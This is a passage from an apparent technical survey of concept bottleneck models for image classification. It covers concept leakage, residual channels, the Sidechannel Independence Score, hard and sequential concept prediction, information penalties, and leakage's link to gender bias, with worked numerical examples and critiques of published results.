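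The concepts could contribute little to the ECBM's predictions in this benchmark, because its energy formula gave the image–label term a weight of 1 and the concept–label term a weight of 0.01 when it made predictions. Suppose the image term favours "Glorp" by 3 units of energy and the concept term favours "Drent" by 10. The total still favours "Glorp" by $3 - 0.01 \cdot 10 = 2.9$ units. The concept term would have to favour "Drent" by more than 300 units to change the answer. Xu and colleagues give a weight of 0.3 for the concept–label term in their own experiments. With that weight, the two terms in this example would cancel out, so the concepts may matter more in other versions of the model.

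The benchmark's researchers also retrained the ECBM without the loss terms that train it on the concepts. Its accuracy before any intervention rose in all four training runs, by about 8 points on average. Training on the concepts had apparently made the image features less useful for predicting the label.

Xu and colleagues present evidence that the ECBM reduces leakage, and the near-zero scores are consistent with that. But if the model made a prediction without using the concept scores, those scores don't explain it, even if they are free of leakage.

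Examining the channel's contents can instead overstate how much predictions depend on it. The 12 concepts in the robot benchmark describe only six of the ten types of feet, and 40% of the test robots have one of the other four. A concept embedding model could in principle identify these feet through its vectors. A probe trained on these robots' vectors distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy in each of four runs. In three of those runs, however, the label head made little use of this information. For the six familiar types, the head's logit for "Glorp" was 7.6 to 13.3 higher with pointy feet than with flat ones. For the four unfamiliar types, the difference was only 0.1 to 1.6 in three runs, but 7.7 in the fourth.

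To find out whether a prediction depends on the channel, it is therefore necessary to change the channel and compute the prediction again.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra propose running the model twice on each input. In "default mode" the model computes the channel contents $z$ from the image as usual. In "bottleneck mode" they replace $z$ with a value that is the same for every image, so the image can affect the prediction only through the concepts. In the general formula for residual channels, this replaces $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that doesn't depend on $x$.

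The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer. If $y_n$ is the normal prediction for input $n$ and $\bar y_n$ is the prediction with the channel replaced, then over $N$ inputs

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_n = \bar y_n],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the predictions agree and 0 if they don't. The calculation needs no concept labels or final labels. A plain CBM has no channel, so its SIS is always 100%.

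Suppose a model predicts whether a bird migrates from a hard wing score $c$ and a single channel unit $z$. The head computes $\ell = 2c + 3z - 2.5$ and predicts "yes" if $\ell$ is positive. The average of $z$ over ten birds is 0.5, so bottleneck mode sets $z$ to 0.5 for all of them.

| Number of birds | Wing score $c$ | Channel $z$ | Normal logit | Logit with $z = 0.5$ | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
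| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | Yes |

The predictions agree for eight of the ten birds, so the SIS is 80%. But in default mode the model predicts "yes" exactly when $z$ is 1, regardless of wing colour. The SIS is high only because wing colour and the channel usually lead to the same prediction. So a score of 80% doesn't mean that the concepts determine 80% of the predictions.

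A model that makes no use of its concepts can also have a high SIS if it predicts one answer much more often than the other. Once the channel is fixed, such a model predicts the same answer for every input. If that answer is "no" and the model normally predicts "no" 80% of the time, its SIS is 80%. A useful baseline is therefore the score obtained by always predicting the model's most common answer.

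The problem is worse for a label with many possible values. In MNIST-Addition, where the label is the sum of two handwritten digits, the model has a yes-or-no output for each of the 19 possible sums. Two predictions of different sums still agree on 17 of the 19 outputs, or 89%. For this dataset, Debot and Marra therefore use "subset" versions of accuracy and SIS, which count a match only if all 19 outputs agree.

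A finite test set also leaves some uncertainty about the score. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured score differs from the true one by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P\left(\left|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}} - \mathrm{SIS}\right| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 1,000 test cases, this gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \cdot 1000}} \approx 0.043.$$

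A measured SIS of 60% therefore has an interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62% for the same case, which is too narrow. The inequality guarantees a margin of 2 points with only about 10% confidence, and 95% confidence would take about 4,600 cases. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set.

### Agreement can hide a change in confidence

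SIS counts only changes in the final answer, so the channel can have a large effect without lowering SIS. In the earlier head $\ell = w_c\,c + w_z\,z - 2$, the channel holds an exact copy of the concept and the two weights add up to 4. If half the inputs have the concept, the average channel value is 0.5. The table shows the probability of "yes" when the concept is present, and what happens when a user corrects a concept that the encoder missed.

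| Weight on the concept | Normal probability | Probability with $z = 0.5$ | SIS | Logit after correcting a missed concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 56% | 100% | −1.5 |

In the last row, most of the model's confidence comes from the channel, and correcting the concept doesn't change a wrong "no" to "yes". Yet the SIS is 100%, because probabilities of 56% and 88% both count as "yes". The SIS would be 100% for any positive weight on the concept, however small. Reporting the average change in probability alongside SIS would be more informative.

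### A penalty for using the channel

Debot and Marra do use probabilities when they train a model to depend less on its channel. They add a penalty to the usual losses:

$$L_y + \lambda L_c + \beta\, D\left(p_{\text{default}},\, p_{\text{bottleneck}}\right).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two modes' probabilities for the label, and $\beta$ sets how much this difference matters. For a yes-or-no label, $D$ can be the absolute difference between the two probabilities of "yes". SIS would be unsuitable as a training target because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of agreements unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero.

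In the example with the copied concept, the label loss is the same for all three rows. The penalty is lowest for the first row, where the difference in probability is 0, compared with 0.15 in the middle row and 0.32 in the last. Training with the penalty therefore favours putting all the weight on the concept.

The penalty lets the channel contain anything, including information about the concepts, as long as the head's predictions stay nearly the same without it. When the concepts are incomplete, the penalty conflicts with accuracy, because the information they leave out can improve accuracy only by changing some predictions. A larger $\beta$ then makes the model less dependent on the channel but also less accurate.

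Label information blocked from the channel could move into the concept scores, where SIS can't detect it. Debot and Marra guard against this in their experiments by rounding the concept scores and preventing the label loss from changing them. A model trained jointly on soft scores would have neither protection, so it would need a separate test for leakage.

### What the experiments found

They tested five designs on CelebA and MNIST-Addition: concept embedding models, two designs whose heads apply logical rules, and two hybrid CBMs, one with a linear head and one with a neural network head. On CelebA, the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", and the concepts were the other facial attributes. Unlike the concepts in MNIST-Addition, these don't fully determine the labels.

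Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS on both datasets, including models with flexible heads that didn't need the channel for MNIST-Addition. With the penalty, models with flexible heads reached high accuracy on this task without relying on the channel.

Models with simpler heads, which can't add the digits themselves, had to give up either accuracy or independence. CMR, the rule-selection model, should have been able to avoid this by combining its rules, but it didn't learn suitable ones. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts and let it learn three more, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence. CMR's head was therefore expressive enough, and the problem was how it learned its rules.

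On CelebA, the models could become much more independent of the residual channel if they lost some accuracy. The plots of this tradeoff cover penalty weights of up to 5 and include only the configurations that no other configuration beats on both accuracy and independence, so they show what a designer can achieve by trying many settings rather than what a typical setting will produce.

The penalty also did better than two other methods of encouraging a model to use its concepts, which Debot and Marra tested in the hybrid CBM with a neural head. The first, which sets the whole channel to zero for randomly chosen batches of training examples, raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. The second, which trains one predictor on the concepts alone and lets the channel add a correction to its output, raised SIS only slightly. This is probably because both methods train the model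 to predict well from its concepts, but neither penalises it for changing its prediction when the channel is available.

The hybrid CBM with a linear head is the clearest example of the penalty improving a model with little loss of accuracy. The penalty lowered the best accuracy on CelebA from 84.94% to 84.75%. In the most accurate model without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights for the label "young" belonged to unlabelled units. In the one with it, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair", and concepts had a much larger share of the total weight.

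These weights are easier to read, but they are weaker evidence of independence than the predictions, because an unlabelled unit with large values can affect the output even with a small weight. The small loss of accuracy may also be specific to this dataset, where the many other facial attributes provide a lot of evidence about age.

The penalty also made interventions more effective. Debot and Marra took the most accurate configuration of each design, retrained it with different penalty weights, and corrected its concepts in a random order. The models trained with the penalty were more accurate after the corrections. This test doesn't involve SIS or bottleneck mode, so it separately supports the claim that the penalty changed how the models use their concepts.

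### How the replacement value affects the score

SIS depends on the value that replaces the channel, and no choice is neutral. In the last row of the table with the copied concept, replacing $z$ with its average gives an SIS of 100%. Replacing it with 0 makes every answer "no", and replacing it with 1 makes every answer "yes", so both give an SIS of 50%.

An average can also be a value that the channel never takes. Suppose $z$ is always either −1 or 1, equally often, and the head computes $\ell = 4c + 3z^2 - 5$. Since $z^2$ is always 1, the logit is 2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent, so the channel has no effect on the normal prediction. But replacing $z$ with its average, 0, lowers the logits to −1 and −5. The model then predicts "no" for every input, and if half the inputs have the concept, the SIS is only 50%. The test would wrongly suggest that the model relies on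 its channel.

A more accurate method would be to run the head with the channel contents of every training image and average the resulting probabilities. In this example, that would give the correct SIS of 100%. Debot and Marra start from this definition, but it requires running the head once per training image for every prediction. For models trained without the penalty, they therefore use a single average vector when the channel is a vector. The tests in which Zabounidis and colleagues put arbitrary values in the channel have a similar weakness, since the head may fail only because it has never received such values.

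Models trained with the penalty learn the replacement value along with their other parameters. This reduces the compute needed for training and ensures that the head is trained on this value. In CMR, it also lets the head apply all the rules at once and output "yes" if any rule does, whereas averaging the channel amounts to uncertainty about which single rule to apply.

As a result, the comparison between models with and without the penalty also compares two kinds of replacement. Some of the rise in SIS may come from a replacement value that suits the head better. The improved response to interventions suggests this isn't the whole explanation, but computing SIS with several replacement values would show how much it matters.

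### Why good interventions don't rule out a bypass

A model can respond well to corrections to its concepts and still depend heavily on its residual channel. Debot and Marra point out that intervention results depend on how much the model uses its concepts, which is not the same as how little it uses the channel. The results also depend on the architecture and on whether the corrected values resemble those the head received in training.

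Suppose a model has to recognise species A, the only one of four equally common species with both black wings and a hooked bill. Its only concept, $c$, is 1 if the wings are black, and the residual channel, $z$, is 1 if the bill is hooked. The head computes $\ell = 4c + 4z - 5.5$, which is positive only if both are 1. Once a user has corrected $c$, every prediction is right, so interventions work perfectly.

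Replacing $z$ with its average value of 0.5 changes the logit to $4c - 3.5$, so the model predicts "yes" for every bird with black wings. The prediction changes for species B, which has black wings and a straight bill, so the SIS is 75%. In default mode, the model correctly rejects birds of species B because of their bills, but a user who inspects the concepts sees only that the wings are black.

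As soon as a user corrects a concept in the robot benchmark, the ECBM drops its image–label term and predicts from the concepts. With a better-chosen set of seven concepts, its accuracy was 87.3% before any correction, 85.0% when users could correct one concept per robot, and 91.0% when they could correct all seven. The last figure is close to the ordinary CBM's 92.0%, but the ECBM drops the image–label term only after a user intervenes.

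*Measuring What Matters* includes a test that separates the effect of this switch from the effect of the corrections. The test replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1, so no concept changed between present and absent. With the seven concepts, the ordinary CBM's accuracy didn't change, while the ECBM's fell by 11.2 points on the robots selected for intervention. With concepts labelled by CLIP, the ECBM lost 44.5 points when given its own rounded predictions and 43.2 when given the true values. Almost all of the loss therefore came from removing the direct path from image to label. The figures would be smaller across all robots, because the test selected those whose predictions were most likely to change.

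This test measures changes in accuracy, so it can miss changed predictions when as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Counting how often the prediction stays the same would give the ECBM a score much like SIS.

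## Preventing leakage by restricting what the bottleneck can carry

One way to prevent leakage is to limit how much information the bottleneck can carry. The strictest common version is the hard CBM, which trains the encoder and the label head separately on true concept values and passes only zeros and ones between them.

### Hard scores

Rounding discards the encoder's doubts along with any hidden information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the doubts by treating each soft score as a probability. They draw $M = 200$ random lists of zeros and ones from these probabilities and average the head's predictions:

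$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid c^{(m)}).$$

In the migration example, a head trained on the true wing colour gives migration a probability of 0.5 for either colour. The average is therefore 0.5 whether the wing score is 0.9 or 0.8, so the hidden bit has no effect. If wing colour did help to predict migration, a score of 0.9 instead of 0.8 would change the prediction slightly, but only by an amount set by the relationship between wing colour and migration.

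Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why hard CBMs are often less accurate than soft ones. First, the concepts may leave out something the label depends on, which a soft model can make up for by leaking. Second, the encoder predicts each concept separately, so it ignores correlations between them. Suppose every animal has either fur or scales, but not both, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5 for a blurred photograph. Sampling the two concepts separately then produces an animal with both a quarter of the time and with neither a quarter of the time. The head's training data included no such animals, so its predictions for them are arbitrary.

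### Predicting concepts one after another

To capture correlations, Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction depend on the earlier ones:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

For the blurred animal, the model first draws fur with probability 0.5. If it draws fur, the probability of scales becomes 0, and otherwise it becomes 1, so every list describes a possible animal.

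Interventions need an extra step, because correcting a later concept should also affect the earlier ones. The model samples the uncorrected concepts in order and inserts the user's values to form complete lists of concepts. It then weights each list by the probability it would have assigned to the user's values, given the concepts before them. If a user confirms that an animal has scales, lists with fur get a weight of 0 and lists without fur get a weight of 1, so the prediction for fur is corrected too.

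The table shows results on CUB. Concept accuracy here is the share of photographs for which the model predicts all 112 concepts correctly, which is much stricter than the usual average over concepts.

| Model | All concepts correct | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
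| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Most of the gap in concept accuracy between soft and hard models must have a cause other than leakage, which Havasi and colleagues blame for it. The soft independent model and the hard model train their encoders on the same concept loss, without the label, yet their concept accuracy differs by 20 points. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and used a small neural network as its head, while the soft model trained for 60 passes and used a linear head. On hospital records, where both encoders trained for equally long, their concept accuracy was identical.

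The last two rows are a fairer comparison. Predicting concepts in order raised concept accuracy by 13 points and species accuracy by 2, which left the hard model within a point of the best soft one. The task on the hospital records was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using concepts such as "severe fever". Predicting concepts in order raised label accuracy there from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above every soft model.

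The method takes more computing time than a soft CBM, about five times as much on CUB. It also encourages a shortcut on CUB, where the concept labels are fixed for each species. A few early concepts can nearly identify the species, and the model can then infer the other concepts without looking at the relevant body parts.

### Extra latent concepts and the completeness score

Modelling correlations can't supply missing concepts, so Havasi and colleagues add unlabelled yes-or-no units $z$, which they call latent concepts. They use 20 for the hospital data and 100 for CUB. These units form a residual channel, but the labelled concepts stay hard. During training the head receives the true values of the labelled concepts, so it can't learn to rely on anything hidden in their scores.

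A user who wants an explanation based only on the labelled concepts can switch off the channel's link to the image. A small network learns to predict $z$ from the concepts, and the model draws $z$ from that network instead of computing it from the image. If a unit copies wing colour, it then changes when the user corrects wing colour.

Comparing the two ways of choosing $z$ also shows how much information the concept list lacks. The completeness score is

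$$\mathcal C = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)},$$

the share of the available information about the label that the concepts supply. In the four-species example, wing colour alone supplies 1 of the 2 bits, so the score is 0.5. With the bill as well, it is 1.

To estimate the score, write $p_C$ for the probability the model gives the correct label when it draws $z$ from the concepts, and $p_X$ for the probability when it computes $z$ from the image. Then

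$$\mathcal C \approx \frac{H(Y) + \mathbb E[\log_2 p_C]}{H(Y) + \mathbb E[\log_2 p_X]}.$$

If wings are the only concept and the channel is perfect, $p_C$ is 0.5 and $p_X$ is 1, which gives $(2 - 1)/(2 + 0) = 0.5$ as before. But if the channel fails to learn something visible in the image, the denominator is too small and the concept list looks more complete than it is.

With reduced concept sets, the channel closed the accuracy gap between hard and soft models. When Havasi and colleagues drew $z$ from the concepts instead, accuracy fell to that of a model without a channel. Interventions on the hospital data worked as well as in a model trained with every concept. On CUB they were weaker with only one or two groups of concepts but soon caught up as groups were added. The completeness score on CUB reached 1 before the label accuracy obtained from true concepts stopped rising. Some concepts,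 such as the colour of a hidden belly, help to identify the species but aren't visible in the photograph, so a model that sees only the photograph loses nothing without them.

### Averaging hard votes

Lockhart and colleagues preserve uncertainty in another way, using dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons. They leave it on at test time, run the encoder several times on the same input, round each result to 0 or 1, and average the rounded results. If a concept is rounded to 1 ("present") in seven of ten runs, its score is 0.7.

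They tested this on their sets of points in the plane and on handwritten digits. The table shows label accuracy. In the first two rows and the last, the true concepts don't help to predict the label, so accuracy well above 50% indicates leakage. In the other two rows, uncertainty about the concept itself helps to predict the label.

| Dataset | Soft scores | Rounded scores | Average of soft scores | Average of hard votes |
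|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept clear | 85.6% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 49.7% |
| Concept always absent | 98.1% | 47.4% | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Concept slightly unclear for label 1 | 99.5% | 48.6% | 99.8% | 59.5% |
| Concept impossible to determine for label 0 | 99.7% | 51.9% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Digits without threes and fours | 67.3% | 50.5% | 64.9% | 50.2% |

Averaging hard votes removes the leak, but averaging the soft scores does not. Averaging hard votes also recovers most of the useful uncertainty when the concept is impossible to determine, but little of it when the concept is only slightly unclear.

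The method works because the runs disagree only about points close to the boundary. In the first dataset, all four clusters lie well away from the boundary, so the votes are nearly unanimous and no longer reveal how far each point is from it. But the average of the votes is still a soft value. If points near the boundary differed in some unrelated way, their votes could leak that difference, and these datasets don't test for it.

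### Penalising extra information

A penalty can leave the scores soft and make extra information costly during training. The ordinary concept loss requires a score to predict its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. That missing requirement is

$$I(\hat C_i; X \mid C_i) = 0,$$

which means that once the wing colour is known, the wing score reveals nothing more about the photograph.

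To turn this into a loss, suppose the encoder computes a score $m(x)$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Choose a target score $\mu_c$ for each value of the concept. The conditional information is the average divergence between the distribution of scores for one photograph and the distribution for all photographs with the same concept value. Replacing the second distribution with any other can only increase the average. If the replacement is a normal distribution centred on the target, with the same $\sigma$, the result is

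$$I(\hat C_i; X \mid C_i) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb E\left[(m(X) - \mu_{C_i})^2\right]}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

So the penalty is the squared distance from the target. In the migration example, the black-winged birds have scores of 0.9 and 0.8. With a target of 0.85 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the bound is 0.72 bits, while the score carries about 0.49 bits about migration once the wing colour is known. Giving every black-winged bird a score of 0.85 reduces both the bound and this extra information to zero. The noise is needed because without it a head could still distinguish 0.8501 from 0.8499.

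Scores can still reflect uncertainty under the penalty. For a blurred photograph, the score with the lowest expected penalty lies between the two targets, in proportion to the probability of each wing colour. But the penalty prevents a score from making up for a missing concept, so an incomplete list of concepts reduces accuracy.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a broader penalty, to all the information the scores $\hat C$ hold about the image. It maximises

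$$I(Z;\hat C) + I(\hat C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;\hat C),$$

where $Z$ is the encoder's internal features. In practice, the usual concept and label losses stand in for the first two terms. The two penalties differ because

$$I(X;\hat C) = I(C;\hat C) + I(X;\hat C \mid C).$$

The broad penalty applies equally to information about the true concepts and to all other information, so the other loss terms have to keep the concept information in the bottleneck. Those terms also preserve task leakage. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.5$. At that setting, the hidden bit in the migration example would add 0.5 bits to the weighted penalty and lower the label loss by up to 1 bit, so including it would still reduce the total loss. The penalty mainly discourages information that doesn't help to predict the label.

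On CUB, the penalty raised a jointly trained CBM's species accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7% and lowered its Oracle Impurity Score from 4.7% to 2.0%. When the most predictive half of the concepts was removed, the penalty lowered the impurity score only from 16.3% to 13.2%. It improved accuracy under intervention more clearly, from 54% to about 65% when averaged over the number of corrected concept groups.

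These gains may not come from compression. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that the plain CBMs held less information about the image than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. The paper's explanation is that plain CBMs compress too much and lose useful information. But changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.75 also left species accuracy between 72.4% and 72.9%. Unlike the plain models, the penalised ones add noise to their concept logits, which could explain part of the difference. The impurity score is also weak evidence because it varies so much between repeated measurements.

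### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

Restricting each score is of limited use if a decision combines hundreds of them. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, trained a CBM to recognise activities from CLIP's scores for many automatically generated concepts. The model correctly classified one photograph of someone frying food, and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". However, 332 concepts contributed, and with only the top 25, the model predicted "cooking" instead. The other 307 together had about as much weight as the top eight, so a short list of reasons would have misrepresented the decision.

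Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose reporting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts used to predict each label. For a linear head with weights $W$ and $L$ labels,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf 1[W_{li} \neq 0].$$

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class, so a model that classifies 200 species with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 non-zero weights, however many concepts are in its list. Designers reach a chosen NEC by penalizing the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Capping the NEC limits leakage because, by the random-layer theorem, a head that can combine only a few arbitrary scores usually can't reconstruct the original classifier.

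VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from an object detector. With NEC fixed at 5, it was between 4.27 and 51.09 points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Its concepts are evidently more useful than theirs when the head can use only a few, but this doesn't prove that its concepts are free of leakage.

A cap also can't limit what a single score carries. Take the wing scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for species A to D, and let a linear head compute these logits from the score $s$:

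$$A: 3s - 1.5, \qquad B: 2s - 0.65, \qquad C: s - 0.15, \qquad D: 0.$$

The right species always gets the highest logit. The NEC is only 0.75, but the head still uses the hidden bit about the bill in the wing score.

### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo use their decision trees to contain leakage as well as measure it. Soft scores can only extend the tree built from true concepts, so leakage can refine a decision but can't replace the yes-or-no questions that led to it. If the encoder was trained separately, they first calibrate its soft scores, so that a score of 0.7 means the concept is present about 70% of the time. They don't calibrate the scores of a jointly trained encoder.

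In one example from CUB, the tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers using the true concepts. The extension separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A user can see exactly where the tree starts using the soft score and can stop before that point, but then won't know which of the two woodpeckers it is.

They compared this "mixed" tree with others on CUB, using 45 of the 112 concepts, and on Morpho-MNIST, where the concepts describe the thickness, length and other shape measurements of handwritten digits as small, medium or large.

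| Decision tree | Digits | CUB species |
|---|---|---|
| Hard scores | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Mixed, separately trained encoder | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Soft scores throughout, separately trained encoder | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Mixed, jointly trained encoder, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 83.2% | 56.6% |

With a separately trained encoder, the restriction loses most of the accuracy that soft scores add on CUB. With a jointly trained encoder, the tree recovers far more accuracy because its extensions leak far more. In a smaller test with three digits, a split that added 0.23 bits raised one group's accuracy from 45% to 58% with the separate encoder. With the joint encoder, the split added 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 81%. The tree makes this leakage visible but doesn't show what the leaked information is.

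### Giving each decision its own concepts

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) limits what the bottleneck can carry by replacing the single concept layer with a tree of smaller decisions. To build the tree, the method averages CLIP's image vectors for each label and repeatedly merges the most similar labels. The resulting tree might first separate animals from vehicles and then divide the animals. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts and uses their scores to compute a probability for each branch. Apart from a learned correction, a label's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. If an image has a probability of 0.95 of being an animal, 0.9 of being a pet given that it is an animal, and 0.8 of being a cat given that it is a pet, the product for "cat" is $0.95 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.8 \approx 0.68$.

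A flat model trained for comparison classified a picture as a cat partly because of the concepts "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch, so the model can't use them to distinguish a cat from a dog.

Wang and Paschke tested the models with meaningless concepts, which were random phrases from a dictionary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of objects, a flat model reached 90% accuracy with only 64 random concepts. A Concept Flow Model that divided 64 random concepts among four branching points reached 75%. When each branching point had as many concepts as the whole flat model, the two did about equally well, so the protection comes from having fewer concepts per decision. The table compares random and meaningful concepts, with 60 in total for CIFAR-10 and 400 for the other two datasets. The flat model with meaningful concepts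 is LaBo.

| Dataset | Flat, random | Flow, random | Flat, meaningful | Flow, meaningful | Linear classifier, no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 76.5% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| CUB | 52.2% | 47.1% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 64.9% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

With meaningful concepts, the flow model matches the flat one's accuracy and uses far fewer concepts per label, about 7 instead of 58 on CIFAR-10. It also gains much more from replacing random concepts with meaningful ones. But 76.5% accuracy with random phrases is far above the 10% expected from guessing, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, the tree takes away only 4 points. The test also doesn't show whether the meaningful concepts mean what their names say. One explanation for a correctly identified belted kingfisher listed "orange streaks" that weren't in the picture.

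### Leakage and gender bias

If concept scores carry hidden information about a person's gender, limiting leakage might also make a classifier fairer. Tong and colleagues tested this on 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities. They measured bias amplification, as defined in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), by comparing two "attacker" models. One predicts each person's gender from the classifier's predicted activity alone. The other predicts it from the true activity labels, after random errors have made them as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. The difference between the attackers' accuracies is the bias the classifier adds.

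To reduce leakage, Tong and colleagues kept only the $k$ highest concept scores for each image and set the rest to zero. With $k = 30$, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% when they instead used a sparse head with 31 concepts on average. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the classifier's output and the classifier learns to prevent it.

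| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy, adversarial training | Bias amplification, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without concepts | 44.1% | 8.7% | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| CBM with a sparse head | 41.5% | 8.2% | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| CBM with only the top scores | 43.4% | 7.8% | 42.7% | 6.3% |

The headline 28% reduction in bias comes from combining adversarial training with keeping only the top scores, compared with a classifier that uses neither concepts nor adversarial training. Without adversarial training, keeping only the top scores reduced bias by about 10% compared with the classifier without concepts, and by about 4% compared with the sparse CBM. Adversarial training alone reduced bias by 17% in the classifier without concepts. Reducing leakage therefore seems to help a little, though the study infers leakage from the models' behaviour instead of measuring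 it.

Removing gendered concepts barely reduced bias. Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict gender to find which concepts revealed it. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". Removing the most biased concepts and retraining the model didn't reduce bias at all. The model started with 1,976 scores, all computed from one image vector with far fewer dimensions, so the remaining scores still contained nearly all the information in the deleted ones. Setting about 50 concepts to zero at test time, without retraining, lowered bias amplification by only 0.3 to 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6.

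### The accuracy that no restriction can save

If the concept scores say nothing about the label beyond what the true concepts say, then $I(Y;\hat C \mid C) = 0$. The information they carry about the label is at most

$$I(Y;\hat C) \;\le\; I(Y;C) + I(Y;\hat C \mid C) \;=\; I(Y;C) \;=\; I(Y;X,C) - I(Y;X \mid C).$$

The last term, the information that the image adds to the concepts, is zero if the concept list is complete. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage lacks this information, whatever method prevents the leakage. With wing colour as the only concept, the model lacks 1 bit about the four species and can identify at most half the birds, while an unrestricted model that sees the bill can identify them all. Sometimes accuracy doesn't suffer, because the missing information would only have made correct predictions more confident.

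In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's tests on handwritten digits, with a neural network as the label head, a hard CBM recognised 46.3% of the digits and a jointly trained soft one recognised 98.2%, almost as many as a network without concepts. Coarse measurements of thickness and length don't determine which digit someone wrote, so most of that difference came from information the concepts don't describe.

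## Keeping a residual channel while concepts still steer the prediction

A model with an incomplete list of concepts needs information from outside the list to stay accurate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a residual channel without making concept corrections useless. Early methods were designed to keep concept information out of the channel. Later ones mostly train the label head to use corrected concepts regardless of what the channel contains.

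### Separating the channel from the concepts

In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues compared three separation methods against a plain residual channel. During training, the head received the true concepts, and the label loss updated the channel but not the concept encoder. The head couldn't learn to use anything hidden in the concept scores, so the channel was the only route for leakage.

Two of the methods remove correlations. One penalises the covariance between concepts and residual units:

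$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left(\tfrac1b\, C^\top Z\right)_{ij}^2,$$

where the rows of $C$ and $Z$ hold the concepts and residual units for the $b$ images in a training batch. As printed, the sum skips the entries with $i = j$, so nothing stops the first residual unit from copying the first concept. The other method, iterative normalisation, transforms concepts and residual units together until all of them are nearly uncorrelated. Both methods can miss nonlinear dependence.

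The third method penalises an estimate of mutual information. A second network $q$ learns to predict the residual $z$ from the concepts $c$, and the penalty compares its success on pairs from the same image with its success on pairs from different images:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{same image}}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid c)\right] - \mathbb E_{\text{different images}}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid c)\right].$$

Suppose a residual unit agrees with a yes-or-no concept for 90% of images, both values are equally common, and $q$ has learned this agreement rate. The first average is $0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$. When the unit and the concept come from different images, they agree half the time, so the second average is about −1.74 and the penalty is 1.27 bits. The mutual information is only 0.53 bits, but the penalty is an upper bound on it when $q$ is accurate, so driving the penalty to zero also removes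 the mutual information.

The table shows label accuracy under the tests described earlier, in which Zabounidis and colleagues replaced either the concepts or the channel's contents.

| Dataset | Method | Unchanged | True concepts | Concepts from another image | Arbitrary residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Plain channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
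| CIFAR-100 | Iterative normalisation | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB | Plain channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
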